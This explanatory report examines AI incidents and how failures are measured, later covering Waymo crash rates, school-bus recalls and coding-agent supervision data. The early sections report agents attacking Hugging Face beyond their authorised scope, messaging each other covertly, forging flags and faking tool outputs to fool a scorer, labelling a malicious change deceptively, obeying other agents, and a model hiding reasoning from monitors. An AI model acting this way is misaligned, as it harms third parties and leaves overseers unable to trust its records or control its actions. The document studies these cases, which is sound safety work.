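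Hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always work. The monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. It flagged none of the tool calls or results, perhaps because the harm was hard to recognise from them alone. One possible remedy is to run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, and investigate when they disagree.

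Other safeguards did not depend on whether the model thought it was in a simulation. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three main incidents, but testers switch these filters off because they would also block the exercises. A newer monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment caught the behaviour reliably in Anthropic's own checks.

### Where the bias may come from

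Anthropic found no single cause in Mythos 5's training. Models learn much of their behaviour by trial and error in artificial environments, so they may come to expect a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card, by reasoning that the website was not real. It was right about the websites, but the same habit is dangerous in deployment, where the model may still expect a simulation and still consider harmful acts acceptable in one.

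Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable, but now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, the researchers trained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training in more environments of this kind. A language model scored the bias from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke it. The copy's median score fell from 6 to 2, while the released model scored 4.

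Almost all of these findings come from Anthropic, which made the models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to other transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Irregular has begun its own investigation.

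### The Hugging Face intrusion

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had already examined the intrusion that prompted Anthropic's review. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another, but according to the report, about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

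These agents did not mistake Hugging Face for a simulation or for part of their task. Their instructions clearly restricted them to the specified weakness. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were taking part. In the transcripts that METR's classifiers checked for such a mistake, agents often described their behaviour as unintended, and none concluded that the attack was part of the exercise.

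The agents did misread how they would be scored. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They didn't rely on this method, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would study their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how the supposed check worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, although METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

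A false belief therefore helped to cause the attack, but correcting it would have helped the agents cheat more successfully without making them behave better. A clearer statement of scope would probably have made little difference, since the agents already understood the limits. Impossible tasks also contributed, as they did in Anthropic's cases. The ExploitGym paper estimates that agents cannot solve about 30 to 40% of the benchmark's tasks in the intended way.

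The agents may also have been wrong about who could give them permission. They received assignments from other agents, waited for approvals and obeyed vetoes. One reasoned that it could use some credentials because the message board did not prohibit it. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might have led them to treat other agents' messages as legitimate instructions. This could explain some of the cooperation, but it doesn't excuse agents that had already written that the attack was outside their task.

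A few agents held back. One avoided the attack after recognising it as malicious, and another rejected a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried. Some wrote that they had no way to do so.

Anthropic later ran a simplified simulation of the attack. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that a learned drive to get a passing score can lead to such attacks, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI's model acquired that drive in the same way.

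METR had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deceptively labelled a malicious change as harmless. METR could not question the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

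The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents developed ways to fake the output of a tool call in order to fool the scorer they imagined. METR found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts. All of those were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler changes it had missed.

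## Records from systems in everyday use

Accident reports alone can't show how often a system fails, because they leave out how much it was used, such as the miles it drove or the tasks it completed. Driverless cars have the best records for calculating failure rates, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and Waymo also publishes its mileage.

### Waymo's crash rate

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is by Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. Of the eleven crash types it compares, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Those that injured someone were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

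To estimate crash rates for human drivers, the researchers used police records and mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operates. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy streets have more crashes. They also assumed that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the human injury rate by about 47%.

Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

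| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Even without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, reached a similar result using a different method in their preprint *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers'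 rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

The two studies are not fully independent. IIHS chose its own method but relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. It had no alternative because no other company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a rate, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes.

The choice of human benchmark also matters a great deal. IIHS put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo put it at 6.71. Waymo corrected for unreported crashes and weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use, whereas IIHS made no such correction and included Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 76% lower than the human rate by IIHS's method and 90% lower by Waymo's. Both reductions are large, so it is fairly certain that Waymo's rate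 is lower, but the exact percentage is less certain.

Part of the reduction in injuries came from having fewer people to hurt rather than from better driving, since the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that doing better than that average doesn't by itself make a system "safe".

### What a crash rate can't show about misreading

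A crash rate includes crashes that other people caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, while other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times.

Insurance claims against the car's owner are a better guide to who was at fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. In the study, which covered 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers.

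Neither measure counts misreadings that end without a crash. Regulators found a recurring one in Waymo's fleet, and it involved children.

### Cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers generally have to stop and wait, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo cars that failed to do so. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

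Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

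The sensors detected the bus, but the car then misread the situation, treating the bus as held up by traffic when it was actually making traffic stop. Each rule was sensible on its own, but this false belief led the software to apply the wrong one.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to this fault. School districts counted more violations, though some may have had other causes. By late January 2026, Austin had documented 23 and Atlanta nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations.

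Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Dividing the 32 violations by that number would not give an error rate, because the encounters come from every city where Waymo operates and the violations from two school districts. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the company also said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true, but the recall form mentions a review of human violation rates without giving the rates.

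### A low crash rate and a systematic error

The school-bus fault is consistent with Waymo's low crash rate. The company's injury rate over 271.3 million miles corresponds to about 182 crashes. If the fault had caused ten more, each injuring a child, it would have been a scandal, but the rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, which is still 81% below the human benchmark.

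Averages hide these errors because the situation that triggers them is rare. A car drives so few of its miles near stopped school buses that it can handle them badly and still do very well overall. Investigators have to count encounters with school buses separately to detect the problem.

Cars in a fleet also make more similar errors than human drivers do. A person who passes a school bus may have been distracted or in a hurry, and the driver behind them may still stop. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Waymo's recall covered 3,067 cars, an estimated 100% of which had the defect.

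### How a software recall changes a fleet

Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it didn't have to write to owners and wait for them to visit a garage, as a manufacturer does in an ordinary recall. It began installing the correction on 5 November 2025 and had updated every affected car by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed the recall form.

The same system had spread the fault when Waymo installed the August software widely in mid-September. The first known violation followed on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. A software update can therefore introduce a misreading to a fleet as quickly as it can correct one, and a crash rate measured over several years and different software versions is limited evidence about the next release.

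Waymo has also used recalls to restrict where its cars drive while it works on the software. Such restrictions work even if nobody yet understands why the software goes wrong. In one recall, a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This seems at least partly like a bad choice, since the car had detected the water. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. Another recall covered 3,871 cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA records, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June 2026 and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

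Violations continued after the school-bus correction. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

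The car was right to wait and ask an assistant, but the answer was wrong and the car accepted it. The car could have required stronger evidence before it moved, such as a second assistant's answer or a camera image of the stop arm folding in. Better predictions of what bus drivers intend would not have prevented the mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it was reviewing happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it.

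### How people supervise a coding agent

Software agents leave detailed logs, but the companies that hold them publish little. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is an exception. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from agents that customers had built on Claude, but could not join these calls into complete sessions. For its own coding agent, Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and see when the user stepped in. Language models classified the records so that employees did not have to read users' conversations.

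Claude Code can ask for approval before it acts, or users can let it approve everything automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with several hundred sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. (A turn here is everything the agent does between one user message and the next.)

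These two trends fit together if people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they have less to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Letting the agent run saves time when errors are visible and reversible, as many coding errors are, but it doesn't protect against a command that deletes a drive in one step.

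Experience may not be the cause, though. People who have used the tool hundreds of times are probably better programmers, or have tasks that suit it, and those who had bad results may have stopped using it. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and account for those who quit.

Claude Code also paused to ask for clarification more often as the work got harder, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This is useful to know because agents in laboratory tests often failed to notice that a request was incomplete. But the logs don't show how often Claude Code should have asked, because an agent that confidently misreads a request has no reason to pause, and its session looks the same as one in which the request was clear.

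A typical turn lasted less than a minute. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was fairly smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were also giving the agent more ambitious tasks or trusting it more.

Among the tool calls by customers' own agents, about 80% seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and about 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still 8,000 actions in every million. The classifying model had to infer all this from a single call and its context, and it could easily have been wrong about whether anyone was watching.

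### Why builders keep agents on a short lead

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how different organisations design their agents, which usage logs from one company can't show. It draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams that had built agents for actual use. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge whether the results were right.

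The builders preferred simple designs that they could control, mainly for reliability, because they found it hard to make an agent correct and hard to tell whether it was. A limit of ten steps gives a person the chance to catch a misreading before many later actions depend on it, and leaves fewer steps to search for the cause.

The survey's ten steps and Anthropic's 45-minute turns describe different things. Anthropic's figure comes from the longest turns in one coding tool, whose users can run tests to check its work. The survey covers agents across many industries, where a mistake may reach a customer before any test catches it. Agents have also improved since the survey, which is from 2025, so builders may have relaxed these limits. The survey's respondents chose to take part, and people whose projects failed had less reason to answer.

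### Errors that never enter the record

A user may interrupt an agent that hasn't misread anything, because they have changed their mind or grown tired of waiting. But a user who accepts a spreadsheet with a wrong total leaves a record of a successful session. Counts of approvals and interruptions therefore measure supervision, and are weak evidence of how often the agent fails.

Companies also decide which of their records outsiders can see. Waymo publishes enough data for others to repeat its calculations, although they still have to rely on its mileage figures. Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts showed that a developer can search its logs for severe incidents, but nobody outside the company can rerun the search with a broader definition of harm.

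Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. No comparable US rule requires companies to report when an AI agent deletes a customer's files or emails the wrong person. The crash order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and it lets them black out parts of their descriptions. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage, so a later fall in reported crashes could reflect the new threshold instead of better driving.

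Systems also change while researchers measure them. Anthropic released new models during the months its study covers, and Waymo's mileage covers many versions of its software. To tell whether an update introduced a new misreading, researchers would need results for each version and, for software agents, for each combination of model and harness.

Companies could audit a random sample of apparently successful sessions to estimate how often errors go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers checked 1,000 finished tasks against what the users had wanted and found 20 harmful mistakes. The true rate would probably lie between 1.2% and 3.1%. The audit would be slow and expensive, because reviewers would have to ask the users and some mistakes would take weeks to surface. But it would need far fewer tasks than a count of accidents, because it would include mistakes that had not yet caused visible damage.
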